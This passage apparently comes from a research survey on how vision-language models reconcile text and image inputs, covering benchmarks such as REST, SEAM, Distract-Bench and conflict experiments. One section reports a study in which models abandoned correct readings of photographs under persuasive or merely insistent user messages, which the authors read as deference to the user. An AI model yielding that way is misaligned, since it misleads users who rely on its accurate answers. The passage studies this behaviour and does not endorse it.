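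*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on REST, a benchmark that presents each question as text, as an image of the text, and in a mixed form with part of the question as text and part as an image. Three of its four question sets already existed: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems). The fourth consists of 150 new puzzles, which no model could have seen in training. Each puzzle gives equations such as 2A + B = 15, in which the letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9, and asks for the value of an expression such as 3B − A + 2C.

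Before solving a question, each model had to transcribe the image. The main results count only questions for which it got every letter and digit right, so failures to recognize the text can't explain them. The consistency score is the share of those questions to which a model gives the same answer in all three forms:

RER = (number of questions with answer from text = answer from image = answer from mixed form) / (number of questions)

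GPT-5-mini had the highest score, 90.7%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 90.3%. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had the lowest, 6.6%, but it barely beat guessing on the multiple-choice questions, so its score is a poor measure of consistency. Including the questions with transcription errors changed every model's score by less than two points. *Same Content, Different Answers* also gives a few results for larger models, in which InternVL-78B and Qwen-72B were only marginally more consistent than smaller models from the same families.

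Most models did better with text, but the differences in accuracy were often small. A model could score about the same in each form and still answer many problems differently. On the equation puzzles, Mistral-Small scored 60.7% from text, 62.0% from images and 62.0% from the mixed form. Yet it gave the same answer in all three forms to only 41.3% of the puzzles, and it solved 82.0% in at least one form. The control for chance would help show whether Mistral-Small handles images and text differently or is so unsure of these puzzles that any change would have flipped some answers.

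REST+, a harder version of REST, shows the same text in ten different images. Changing the colour or resolution affected accuracy even when the models had transcribed the text correctly, but changing the font did not. GPT-5-mini's consistency was 67.6%, and the best model, InternVL3-14B, reached 72.1%. Fourteen of the 15 models scored lower on REST+ than on REST, but the two scores are hard to compare because REST+ uses only MMLU questions and requires many more answers to match. The REST+ results still show that some of the inconsistency arises between images, with no change of modality.

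Telling the models to transcribe the image before solving the problem had mixed effects. On the equation puzzles, it raised Qwen-2.5-32B's score from 75.2% to 85.2% but cut InternVL3-2B's from 33.3% to 9.3%. This inconsistency suggests that the models weren't simply forgetting to read carefully.

*VisTIRA* (2026) gives similar comparisons for competition-style mathematics problems from the NuminaMath collection. GPT-5 scored 79.9% from text and 73.9% from images. The gap was 5.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 2.2 for the newer Qwen3-VL-2B and 1.1 for Qwen3-VL-4B. The paper attributes the smaller gaps to stronger vision encoders and better training. Both gaps are clearly small, but the two newer models answered a random subset of 814 problems, where 1.1 points amounts to nine problems, so the difference between them is too slight to read much into.

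### When the image has a notation of its own

Chess players write a position as a line of letters and digits or show it on a board. The two look nothing alike, but a competent reader can convert either into the other. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, built a benchmark from four fields with such pairs of notations:

- **Chess:** a line of text in FEN notation, or a picture of the board.
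- **Chemistry:** a SMILES string, which spells out a molecule's atoms and bonds, or a structural diagram.
- **Music:** ABC notation, which uses letters for notes, or sheet music.
- **Graph theory:** a matrix of 0s and 1s that records which points have a connection, or a drawing of the points and lines.

Each field has four tasks of 200 questions, for a total of 3,200, and every question has four options. Eighteen of the 21 models did better with text than with images. The three exceptions were small open models that scored between 28.9% and 35.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

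Tang, Jiao and colleagues also measured how often a model chose the same option in both forms. More accurate models will agree with themselves more often simply because they are right more often, so they calculated a baseline for a model that handles the two forms independently. If p is its accuracy from text and q its accuracy from images, and it picks among the three wrong options at random, the expected agreement is:

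pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3

Their version uses a single accuracy for both forms. The last column below applies the formula with the two actual accuracies.

| Model | Text | Image | Agreement | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% | 62.7% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7% | 65.3% | 63.0% | 54% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 82.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 56.0% | 53.7% | 42% |
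| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.7% | 47.5% | 44.7% | 34% |

GPT-5's accuracies differed by 17.2 points, so its agreement could have been as high as 82.8%, but it was much closer to the figure expected under independence. Even the ten points above that figure may not reflect any shared understanding, because some questions are easy in both forms and others are hard in both, which raises agreement by itself. Random variation between runs lowers agreement.

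The gap between text and image is much larger in SEAM than in tests that use pictures of text. When the text became an image, GPT-5-mini lost an average of 1.3 points across the four REST question sets and 13.4 points in SEAM. GPT-4o-mini lost 4.2 and 14.4 points. The comparison is rough because the questions and settings differ, but it suggests that these models have far more trouble interpreting a diagram than reading printed words.

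The gap between text and image scores also depends heavily on the notation. In music, GPT-5 scored 80.6% from text and 34.3% from sheet music. In chess, it did slightly better from an image of the board (74.6%) than from text (71.0%). Tang, Jiao and colleagues suspected that models split FEN strings, which describe chess positions in text, into unhelpful tokens, for example by treating two adjacent pawns, "PP", as one unit. When they forced a more sensible split on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, its accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They think the better split may have helped while the model's unfamiliarity with it hurt, but the experiment gives no support for the token explanation.

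In the image tests, the models made severe errors on graph drawings when the border between two of the encoder's patches fell near a crossing of lines. They invented or missed connections around that crossing. These errors come from misreading the drawing, which happens before a model could weigh the image against conflicting text.

The paired notations are not fully equivalent. For instance, a FEN string records whether a player may still castle, which a picture of the board can't always show. According to Tang, Jiao and colleagues, this affects very few questions. Lower resolution, greyscale and a 180-degree rotation changed accuracy by at most 3.1 points, so incidental features of the drawings are unlikely to explain the large gaps.

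### Adding a correct image to a correct text

When Tang, Jiao and colleagues gave the 21 models each question as both text and an image, accuracy was higher than with text alone in ten models and lower in eleven, even though the two forms were equivalent and a model could ignore one of them. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 66.5% to 51.4%.

Almost all of GPT-5's gain came from graph theory. In the other three fields its accuracy changed by an average of 0.2 points. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano show the same pattern. The graph theory results are also where the harm to some other models is easiest to see:

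| Model | Matrix | Drawing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 68.4% | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9% | 44.6% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8% | 49.6% | 73.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 97.4% | 41.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58.1% | 33.9% | 41.4% |

GPT-5 scored a surprising 99.9% with both the matrix and the drawing. It would have scored about 93% if its errors in the two forms were independent and it always chose correctly when either form alone would have given it the answer. The matrix must contain everything essential, because Claude 4 Sonnet scored 97.4% without the drawing. The three GPT-5 models differ in size but scored similarly from the matrix alone (76.8% to 79.1%), so they may all have misunderstood some convention in the text that the drawing clarified. If so, the drawing helped them understand the text, which is a narrower benefit than giving them a second way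 to find the answer.

Across three Claude Sonnet models, the harm from adding the drawing to the matrix nearly disappeared. Adding it lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 26.6 points, leaving it little better than with the drawing alone. The drop was 12.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 0.3 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Better graph reading doesn't explain the change, since the models' accuracy from drawings alone was 44.6%, 49.6% and 41.4%, respectively. The later models seem to have become better at relying on the matrix when they had one. None of these models is current, and the trend may have continued.

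Following the weaker source can't fully explain the losses, though. In chemistry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.6% from text, 81.3% from diagrams and 68.8% from both. If it had relied on either the text or the diagram for each question, and read it as well as it did alone, it would have averaged at least 81.3% unless it tended to choose the one that led to a wrong answer. More likely, the longer, mixed prompt itself made the model reason worse.

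In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied the same issue with logic problems, controlling how the facts were spread across text, images and audio. They found that an extra modality improved reasoning only when it offered an independent and sufficient route to the answer. Each image in SEAM is sufficient on its own but repeats the facts in the text, which may be why the gains outside graph theory were so small, even for GPT-5.

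The agreement rates hint at which form the models used when they had both. All 10 proprietary models matched their text-only answers more often than their image-only answers. For GPT-5, the rates were 87.6% and 65.7%. Eight of the 11 open models matched their image-only answers more often. Gemma-3-27B matched its image-only answers 57.5% of the time and its text-only answers 49.7% of the time, even though it was more accurate with text alone. This resembles image-following, but a match doesn't prove that the model used the image, because the correct answer is the same in both forms and the model could have reached the same wrong option through a different mistake.

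## Experiments in which the equation and the graph disagree

Researchers can find out which of two sources a model used by changing one so that they support different answers. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this with equations, plots and networks, and found that some models tend to answer from a plot rather than an equation. Other researchers, working mostly with photographs, found models that answered from a false sentence even when a clear picture contradicted it.

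### Building the contradictions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues always left the picture alone and altered the text. For the root problems, they chose random roots between −10 and 10, built polynomials of degree 1 to 4 from them, and plotted the curves. They then replaced one root in the written expression. Suppose the plotted curve has roots 2 and 3:

(x − 2)(x − 3) = x² − 5x + 6

Replacing the 3 with a 7 gives the expression that goes into the text:

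(x − 2)(x − 7) = x² − 9x + 14

The curve still crosses the horizontal axis at 2 and 3, so an answer of {2, 3} is image-following and an answer of {2, 7} is text-following. A model could discover the conflict by substituting x = 3 into the written expression, which gives 9 − 27 + 14 = −4, so 3 can't be a root. The prompt included an instruction to use both the plot and the expression, but no warning that the two might disagree.

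In the convexity problems, a model has to say whether a function is convex (its curve bends upwards, like a bowl) or concave (like a dome). The researchers multiplied every coefficient in the expression by −1 but kept the original plot. For example, a model would be given the expression −x² − 1, which has a second derivative of −2 and is concave, with the bowl-shaped plot of x² + 1, which has a second derivative of 2 and is convex.

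The connectivity problems ask whether any path joins two highlighted points in a network. As in SEAM, the image is a drawing of the network and the text is a matrix of its links. The researchers edited the matrices by hand, changing as little as they could. They avoided linking the two highlighted points directly, because that would have made the problem trivial. Suppose the drawing shows only the links A–B and C–D, and the question is about A and D. Adding B–C to the matrix creates the path A–B–C–D, though the drawing still shows two separate pieces.

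These three sets contain 400, 256 and 128 problems. Another set has 99 physics and chemistry questions, and one more has 846 photographs, each paired with a paragraph that reverses a spatial relation, such as "above" instead of "below".

For each model and task, the researchers calculated a bias score:

B = (percentage of image-following answers) − (percentage of text-following answers)

A model that follows the image 70% of the time and the text 30% of the time scores +40. The score includes only problems that the model had solved when the image and the original text agreed, so that its ordinary mistakes wouldn't look like a preference for the image or the text.

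### Which source the models followed

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Llama-3.2-90B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | −44.4 | −29.0 | −29.4 | +56.8 | +42.3 |
| Convexity | −7.8 | −39.8 | −53.9 | −53.5 | −65.2 |
| Connectivity | +37.5 | +38.2 | −7.8 | +23.4 | +52.3 |
| Science | +6.0 | −44.4 | −46.4 | −42.4 | +19.1 |
| Photographs | −71.9 | −74.4 | −71.9 | −54.9 | +6.9 |

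Pezeshkpour and colleagues report scores from +56.8 to −74.4 in their April 2025 preprint, but give −85.1 as the lower end in the conference version that November. All five models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Within a task, the models generally relied more on the image as problems got harder. They strongly favoured the text for polynomials of degree 1, but much less from degree 2 upwards. In the connectivity task, they tended to follow the matrix when the network had few links, but at 32 links or more, most followed the drawing every time. In the convexity task, the stronger models relied less on the text as the expressions got longer, while the two Qwen models showed no clear trend.

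Almost every task had exceptions. On connectivity, Llama leaned slightly towards the text, while the other four models favoured the image. On roots, only the two OpenAI models favoured the image overall. On convexity, all five favoured the text, perhaps because a minus sign in front of the leading term often reveals the answer.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that a model tends to follow the source it finds easier, and the results on root-finding problems support this. The plots mark the roots in red, so a model only has to read off the numbers at the marks. GPT-4o found 98.8% of the roots from the plot alone but only 34.7% from the expression alone. Llama did better with the expression (31.6%) than with the plot (16.7%), and it favoured the text. This would also explain the effect of degree, because finding the roots from the expression takes one step at degree 1 but difficult factoring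 at degree 4, while the plot has only three more marks to read.

But ease can't fully explain the preference. GPT-4o was about equally accurate with text and plots on convexity (94.1% and 92.5%) and connectivity (92.9% and 96.0%). Yet it strongly favoured the text on one task and the image on the other, and its bias scores on the two differed by 117.5 points. With the photographs, it scored 98.8% from the paragraph alone and 67.7% from the picture alone, but still slightly favoured the picture. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) also describes four models that did well with either source alone but showed competition between the two when they conflicted.

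The researchers also asked each model which source would be easier to use, and compared its reply with the source it had used. The two matched well in the stronger models. Where they matched poorly, the models' explanations mostly referred to the general type of task rather than the particular problem. A match is only modest evidence that a model's stated view affects its answers, because a model could learn to describe plots as convenient without this changing how it answers.

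The effect of degree could also come from the size of the contradiction, because higher degrees make the contradiction smaller as well as the algebra harder. At degree 1, the altered expression and the plot disagree about the only root. At degree 4, they still agree on three of the four roots, so the text confirms most of the red marks a model reads from the plot.

### When following the image is not a mistake

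Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, an article from the researchers' own lab, describes the shift towards images as a bias but adds that it isn't necessarily bad. The researchers know they changed the expression, but the problem doesn't indicate which source to trust, so an answer of {2, 3} shows that the model favors the image and isn't by itself an error.

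It is also unlikely to be visual override in most cases. GPT-4o found only about a third of the roots from the expression alone, and when it couldn't factor a quartic, it had no calculation for the plot to override. The plots were also accurate, with the roots marked in red, whereas a misleading graph would give the model a wrong impression. GPT-4o's high score on roots shows that it would use a legible plot when it couldn't do the algebra, which is sensible.

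The convexity and connectivity problems have a different weakness, because each has only two possible answers and the researchers changed only the text. A model that always answers "connected" would solve every matching problem in which the points are connected, and the filter would keep exactly those. In the altered matrix, the points are not connected, but the model would still answer "connected", so the benchmark would record 100% image-following for a model that used neither the image nor the text.

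Qwen2-VL-72B's result on connectivity may be partly of this kind. It solved 53.9% of the matching problems, or 69 of 128, and guessing would solve about half. Its score of +38.2 corresponds to a difference of 49 problems, so it apparently followed the image on 59 of the 69 and the text on 10. A habit of answering "connected" would produce much the same numbers. That habit might also contribute to the result for dense networks, where two points usually are connected and a model could guess so without tracing a path. GPT-4o's result is stronger evidence because it solved 96% of the matching problems, so it must have been reading at least one of the sources.

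Altering the picture in half of the problems and the text in the other half would help distinguish a preference for images or text from a habit of repeating the original answer. A model that always repeated its original answer would follow the text when the picture was altered and the image when the text was altered, so its bias score would be close to zero.

The design also holds the quality of the evidence constant. Barua and colleagues note that benchmarks of this kind can't show how a model's preference for one source depends on the certainty of each, a question studied in cue-combination research in psychology. Changing the degree or edge count changes the difficulty of both sources at once.

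### False text against a clear picture

There is also a lot of evidence that models prefer text to images, some of it from tests in which following the text is plainly wrong. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and the brands of websites. For each question of the first three kinds, GPT-4o wrote a short true description that led to the right answer and a short false one that led to a wrong answer. The models saw the image with one of these descriptions or with an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. A sentence before the text warned them that it might contain errors.

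The table shows some of the models' accuracy with the image alone and with a false description added.

| Model | Photographs, image alone | With false text | Mathematics, image alone | With false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 56.3% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 58.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.3% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 55.4% | 28.9% |
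| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 35.8% | 19.7% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B could answer almost 80% of the questions about photographs, and one false description was enough to cut that to under 30%. Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text". They measure it with a text preference ratio, which uses only the questions to which a model gives different answers from the image alone and from the text alone:

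TPR = (share of text answers) / (share of text answers + share of image answers)

GPT-4o's ratio under false text was 18% for documents, 27% for photographs and 49% for mathematics. GPT-4o mini's was about 52% for documents and photographs and 80% for mathematics. Both models were especially likely to give up a correct reading of the image for a false sentence when the image was a mathematical figure, even though that is where one would expect visual override.

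This can be reconciled with the polynomial results. The false descriptions were short and led directly to an answer, while the questions about mathematical figures were hard for every model. In the polynomial problems, the plot showed an answer, but the text required algebra. GPT-4o may have relied on the source that needed less work in both cases. Deng and colleagues also found that when models were certain of either the text or the image and uncertain of the other, they favoured the one they were certain of.

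The brand questions show how much the kind of text matters. They paired a screenshot of a web page with page code that contained the wrong brand name, a trick that phishing sites use. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed the code less than 1% of the time. The accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an open model, fell from 87.4% to 41.4%.

Deng and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training on far more text than images. They derive upper limits on a model's expected error after training on N text-only examples and M examples with images. Each limit includes a share of an error term, ε, that comes from mixing the two kinds of data:

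- **On text-only data:** [M/(N + M)] × ε
- **On data with images:** [N/(N + M)] × ε

If a model is trained on nine text examples for every example with an image, the term is 0.1ε for text and 0.9ε for images. This is a reason to expect weaker performance with images, but a limit on the error doesn't determine which source a model will follow when the two conflict. With the same training, GPT-4o followed the text on convexity and the image on connectivity, so the balance of the training data can't be the only cause.

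In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) put more pressure on the models by arguing with them. From 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, they kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly. They picked a plausible wrong option for each question and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write messages arguing for it. In one example, the highest bird in a photograph is flying and the messages say that it is sitting. One message merely insists on this, and the others offer a spurious argument about the bird's posture, claim expertise in image processing, or use emotional language.

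After a single persuasive message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. This is strong evidence that text can override a clear image, because every model had just read the image correctly. Individual models averaged from 16.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 84.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had written the arguments. Up to three more rounds of persuasion reduced accuracy less than the first.

GPT-4o kept 79.6% to 87.4% of its answers when challenged with the three more elaborate messages but, surprisingly, only 26.4% when challenged with plain insistence. Insistence offers no evidence, not even false evidence like the argument about the bird's posture, so a model that gives way to it is probably deferring to the user.

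The study didn't test a written description in place of the photograph, so its results don't show how much of the 48-point drop comes from weak reliance on images and how much from a general tendency to agree. When Lyu and colleagues made that comparison with their planted sentences, models recovered much less often with photographs, so the use of photographs probably contributed to the drop here too. The experiments also ran with the models' thinking mode off, which may have made them easier to persuade.

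### Newer models and the order of the sources

Some newer models strongly favour images. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that accept sound as well as text and images. Each of the 1,000 examples combined a sentence, a picture and a sound on different subjects, and the model had to choose which subject the example was "mainly about". Eight of the ten models chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture in 72% of examples and the sentence in 7%, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the picture in 82%.

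The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the sentence 52% of the time. When Yan and colleagues removed the sound and left only the sentence and the picture, both favoured the picture, as did the other eight models. Adding the sound, which hardly any model chose, therefore reversed these two models' preference between the sentence and the picture.

Yan and colleagues contrast these results with the "text dominance" of older VLMs, but the tasks are too different to prove a change over time. Yan's examples pair a picture with one short sentence, are arguably mainly about the picture, and have no wrong answer, whereas Deng and colleagues asked questions with correct answers. Testing the newer models on Deng's false descriptions would be a fairer comparison.

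*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (September 2026) removes one important difference between the sources by using the same passage as text and as a picture of that text. It covers 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two sets of factual questions, ConflictQA and NQ-Swap. Each model first answered a question five times from memory, and the researchers kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that contradicted the remembered answer and measured how often the model adopted the passage's answer in all three of three attempts. If F_I is that rate for the picture and F_T the rate for the text, the gap is:

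G = 100 × (F_I − F_T) / (F_I + F_T)

A positive gap means that the model changed its answer more often when the passage was a picture than when it was text. Nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each set of questions. The largest gap was +42.9, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ConflictQA, which means it followed about 53% of the passages as pictures and 21% as text. GPT-5.4's gap was +15.3. Most of the open models had gaps of less than 5 points in either direction on these questions, so the preference for pictures is common but often tiny. The two LLaVA models followed the text more often on both sets.

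The models then received two passages together, one as text and one as an image. The passages gave different answers, and both contradicted the answer the models remembered. The order of the passages often determined which answer the models chose. The table shows the gaps on ConflictQA.

| Model | Picture first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.4 | +84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.8 | +63.4 |
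| GPT-4o | +4.4 | −19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69.0 | +73.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.0 | +58.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.6 | −85.7 |

Most of the open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, favoured whichever source came later. Reversing the order of text and image reversed the preferred source in eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. GPT-4o slightly favoured the earlier source. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, putting the text before the image also increased Phi3.5's preference for text.

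Something about mixing text and pictures makes the order of the passages matter more. A general tendency to favor the later passage doesn't seem to explain this. When both passages were text or both were pictures, only their position could cause a gap, and the gap stayed within about 20 points for every model on ConflictQA.

The gaps also depended on the content of the passages. They were mostly smaller on NQ-Swap, where the conflicting passages are nearly identical apart from the answer, than on ConflictQA, where they are completely different texts.

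The way software prepares an image can also change a model's preference. LLaVA models receive an image as a set of 336-by-336-pixel views. When the researchers prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL this way, its gap for single passages on NQ-Swap went from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Giving LLaVA images resized by Qwen's method barely changed its preference, so preparation can't explain all of the difference between them. The study also tried prompts and further training as remedies, with limited success.

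These pictures contain only printed words, so the results may not carry over to graphs, where the image and the text differ in much more than form. But the effect of order is a problem for any study that always presents its sources in the same order, because a preference for the later source could look like a preference for images. Ghosh and colleagues guard against this in their conflicts between charts and written reports by alternating which source comes first, and they tell the model in the prompt that neither source is privileged.

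## Experiments with misleading marks and misleading figures

In the polynomial experiments, neither source was clearly the right one to follow. Some researchers remove that ambiguity by adding a misleading mark to an image, or plotting data in a misleading way, without changing the correct answer. The model usually still has all the information it needs, so if it solved the original problem and fails the altered one, it has made an error.

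These are the closest controlled tests of visual override, but accuracy scores can't show whether they match it exactly. Visual override also requires the model to work out the right answer to the altered problem before giving the wrong one, as GPT-5.4 apparently did with the parabola.

### Adding a true but irrelevant mark

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, built a benchmark called Distract-Bench from answer-preserving distractors, which are additions to an image that leave the correct answer unchanged but may mislead. One of their examples shows three circles with radii 3, 2 and 1, each touching the other two. The question asks for the area of triangle ABC, whose corners are the centres of the circles. The centres of two touching circles are as far apart as the sum of their radii, so:

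AB = 3 + 2 = 5, AC = 3 + 1 = 4, BC = 2 + 1 = 3

Since 3² + 4² = 5², the triangle has a right angle at C, and its area is ½ × 4 × 3 = 6.

The distractor is a red "30°" inside the largest circle, between two lines that start at its centre, A. Neither line points towards B or C, so the label is true of the lines but has nothing to do with the triangle. A model that takes 30° for the angle at A will calculate:

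½ × 5 × 4 × sin 30° = 5

The real angle at A is about 37°, close enough to 30° that the drawing wouldn't give the mistake away.

Sun and colleagues built the benchmark from 800 questions in three existing collections, two of them mathematical. Annotators added marks to 100 of the images by hand. Each mark had to be meaningful, true and irrelevant to the question, and could also point towards a particular wrong answer. For the remaining images, GPT-5.5 wrote editing instructions modelled on the handmade examples, and the image generator GPT-Image2 produced the new pictures. Human experts then checked every picture and kept 506.

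The main measure is relative robustness, the accuracy on altered inputs divided by the accuracy on the original ones:

RR = P_O / P_I

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% has a relative robustness of 90%. The table's last two columns show how often a model's correct and wrong answers to the marked problems mentioned the mark.

| Model | Without mark | With mark | Relative robustness | Mention in correct answers | Mention in wrong answers |
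|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92.1% | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 90.3% | 27.3% | 44.0% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 88.1% | 16.8% | 35.2% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 85.6% | 12.0% | 32.6% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 85.2% | 16.1% | 39.3% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 84.4% | 21.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% | 35.0% | 50.6% |
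| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 90.2% | 13.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 95.6% | 9.1% | 53.4% |

Five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in reasoning kept 84.4% to 90.3% of their accuracy, while the base model kept 92.1%. Similarly, the base Qwen3-VL model kept 98.6% and the thinking version kept 95.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that long reasoning amplifies an early mistake, because later steps build on the irrelevant cue.

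The evidence that reasoning training makes models easier to mislead is moderate. All five Qwen2.5-VL comparisons use the same base result, so if the base model was lucky on a dozen problems, all five models compared with it would look worse. The Qwen3-VL difference is about 14 problems.

Sun and colleagues also degraded the images in 20 ways, including blur, noise, fog and compression. On the same 506 problems, the reasoning models were on average 1.3 points more robust than their base models to this degradation, but 5.0 points less robust to the misleading marks. The extra training therefore doesn't seem to have made the models more fragile in general, which makes the finding about misleading marks more convincing. The contrast is weak for Qwen3-VL, whose thinking version trailed the base model by 2.0 points with degraded images and by 3.3 points with marks.

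The type of training may matter more than reasoning itself. Chung and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with images made models more consistent across altered versions of a diagram, while fine-tuning with images made them less consistent. OpenVLThinker, which alternates the two methods, was the least robust of the five models on Distract-Bench. MM-Eureka, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did somewhat better, but two models are far too few to settle whether the type of training matters more.

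Irrelevant pictures often do little harm. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues added unrelated images, such as landscapes and abstract art, to school science questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.0%. MM-Eureka lost about one point with these images and 6.7 points when the distraction was a hint in the text, compared with 9.7 points on Distract-Bench. Unlike a 30° label, a landscape contains nothing to put into a formula. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because o3 lost more than 11 points in MathLens when random shapes were added. A stray shape in a geometry diagram may look like part of the problem.

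Some models improved when Liu and colleagues put an unrelated image next to the original one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MM-Eureka each gained 6.6 points. The extra image can't have contained the answers, so the gain must come from something incidental, such as the format of the prompt. The gain is as large as many of the losses on Distract-Bench.

Distract-Bench has no control for such incidental effects. An image generator produced most of the marked pictures, and it may have introduced small changes that the human checkers missed or thought unimportant. To measure the effect of the misleading content alone, researchers would need to use the same generator to add something harmless to each picture, such as a page number.

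At least one published item is also questionable. It shows the graph of a constant function, f(x) = c, and asks whether the function is even, meaning that f(−x) = f(x) for every x in its domain. The added note restricts the function to x ≥ 0. This makes f(−2) undefined, so the function isn't even and the correct answer changes to "no". Seven of the eight open models gave that answer, which the benchmark would count as an error. Only the Qwen2.5-VL base model ignored the note and gave the expected answer.

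### Did the mark cause the error?

GPT-5 mentioned the mark in 53.4% of its wrong answers but only 9.1% of its correct ones. Every other model also mentioned the mark more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the marks entered the models' reasoning and led to incorrect conclusions.

Hard problems could produce the same association. A model that is stuck may go through everything in the picture, including the mark, and then fail because the problem is too hard for it. GPT-5 gave about 111 wrong answers to the marked problems, and nearly 60 of them mentioned the mark. But it failed about 93 problems without the marks, so the net increase was only about 18. If no answer had changed from wrong to right, about 40 of the 60 mentions would come from problems it had failed anyway. The true number is probably lower, since some answers will have changed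 that way.

Mentioning the mark isn't necessarily harmful either. The Qwen3-VL base model mentioned it in 35.0% of its correct answers, a higher share than any other model, and was also the most robust. A mark could also influence an answer without being mentioned. In one problem, the task is to identify which of three waves has the highest amplitude. The answer is A, but the added label identifies wave C as having the highest frequency. In the published extract, the Qwen2.5-VL base model doesn't mention the label and states that C has the highest amplitude.

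Researchers have to add or remove a statement in the reasoning to find out whether it causes an error. Lyu and colleagues planted false sentences about photographs in the reasoning. True and neutral sentences planted the same way did little damage, so the false content caused the errors, not the interruption. Even on questions that a model had answered with more than 99% probability, it recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time on average.

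The same method would work for Distract-Bench. A researcher could insert "the angle at A is 30°" into a model's reasoning about the unmarked circles, or delete that sentence from its reasoning about the marked ones, and see whether the answer changes.

### Diagrams drawn out of proportion

A diagram can also mislead without any added mark. Suppose the triangle with sides 5, 4 and 3 is drawn so that the angle at C looks like 120°. The printed lengths still fix the area at 6, but a model that relied on the drawing would calculate ½ × 4 × 3 × sin 120°, or about 5.2. This would be a good test of visual override, because the drawing is provably wrong given the lengths.

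Controlled evidence on such diagrams is thin, and the MathLens scores don't isolate the effect of scale. *Tri-Bench* (2025) comes closer. It uses photographs of triangles, some taken with a tilted camera, which changes a triangle's apparent shape. The prompt included a hint about which frame of reference to use. Tilting the camera lowered the accuracy of four VLMs by about 4.1%. Their answers matched the flat shape in the photograph better than the real triangle, with a mean accuracy of about 72% when scored against the flat shape. *Tri-Bench* concludes that the models failed to use the hint and defaulted to how the triangle looked in the image.

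Another explanation is that the models defaulted to one answer. They scored close to 0% on equilateral, isosceles and right-angled triangles, so they may have called almost every triangle scalene (with three unequal sides). Perspective makes most equilateral and isosceles triangles look scalene, so this answer would match the shapes in the photographs more often than the real shapes, even if the models didn't use the photographs.

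An older example may show the reverse, with a known rule overriding the image. *HallusionBench* (2023) tests models on whether three labelled angles add up to 180°, using a triangle figure and an edited version of it. The correct answer is "yes" for the original and "no" for the edited figure. OpenAI's GPT-4V answered "yes" both times and cited the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180°. However, *HallusionBench* attributes the error to poor recognition of geometry, in which case the model may never have detected the edit.

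A better test would use two diagrams for each problem with the same printed lengths, one drawn to scale and one distorted. Researchers would work out in advance which wrong answer a model would get by relying on the distorted proportions. If accuracy fell on the distorted diagrams and the new errors matched that answer, the proportions would be the likely cause. If the errors were scattered, the distorted diagrams might just be harder to read.

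### Charts that distort their own data

Misleading charts have received much more study. In a bar chart with a truncated axis, the vertical axis starts above zero. If two bars stand for 50 and 52 and the axis starts at 48, the visible ratio of their heights is:

(52 − 48) / (50 − 48) = 2

The second bar looks twice as tall, although its value is only 4% higher. An inverted axis reverses the usual direction of the numbers, so a rising line can show a falling quantity. In both charts, a careful reader can still recover the correct values from the axis.

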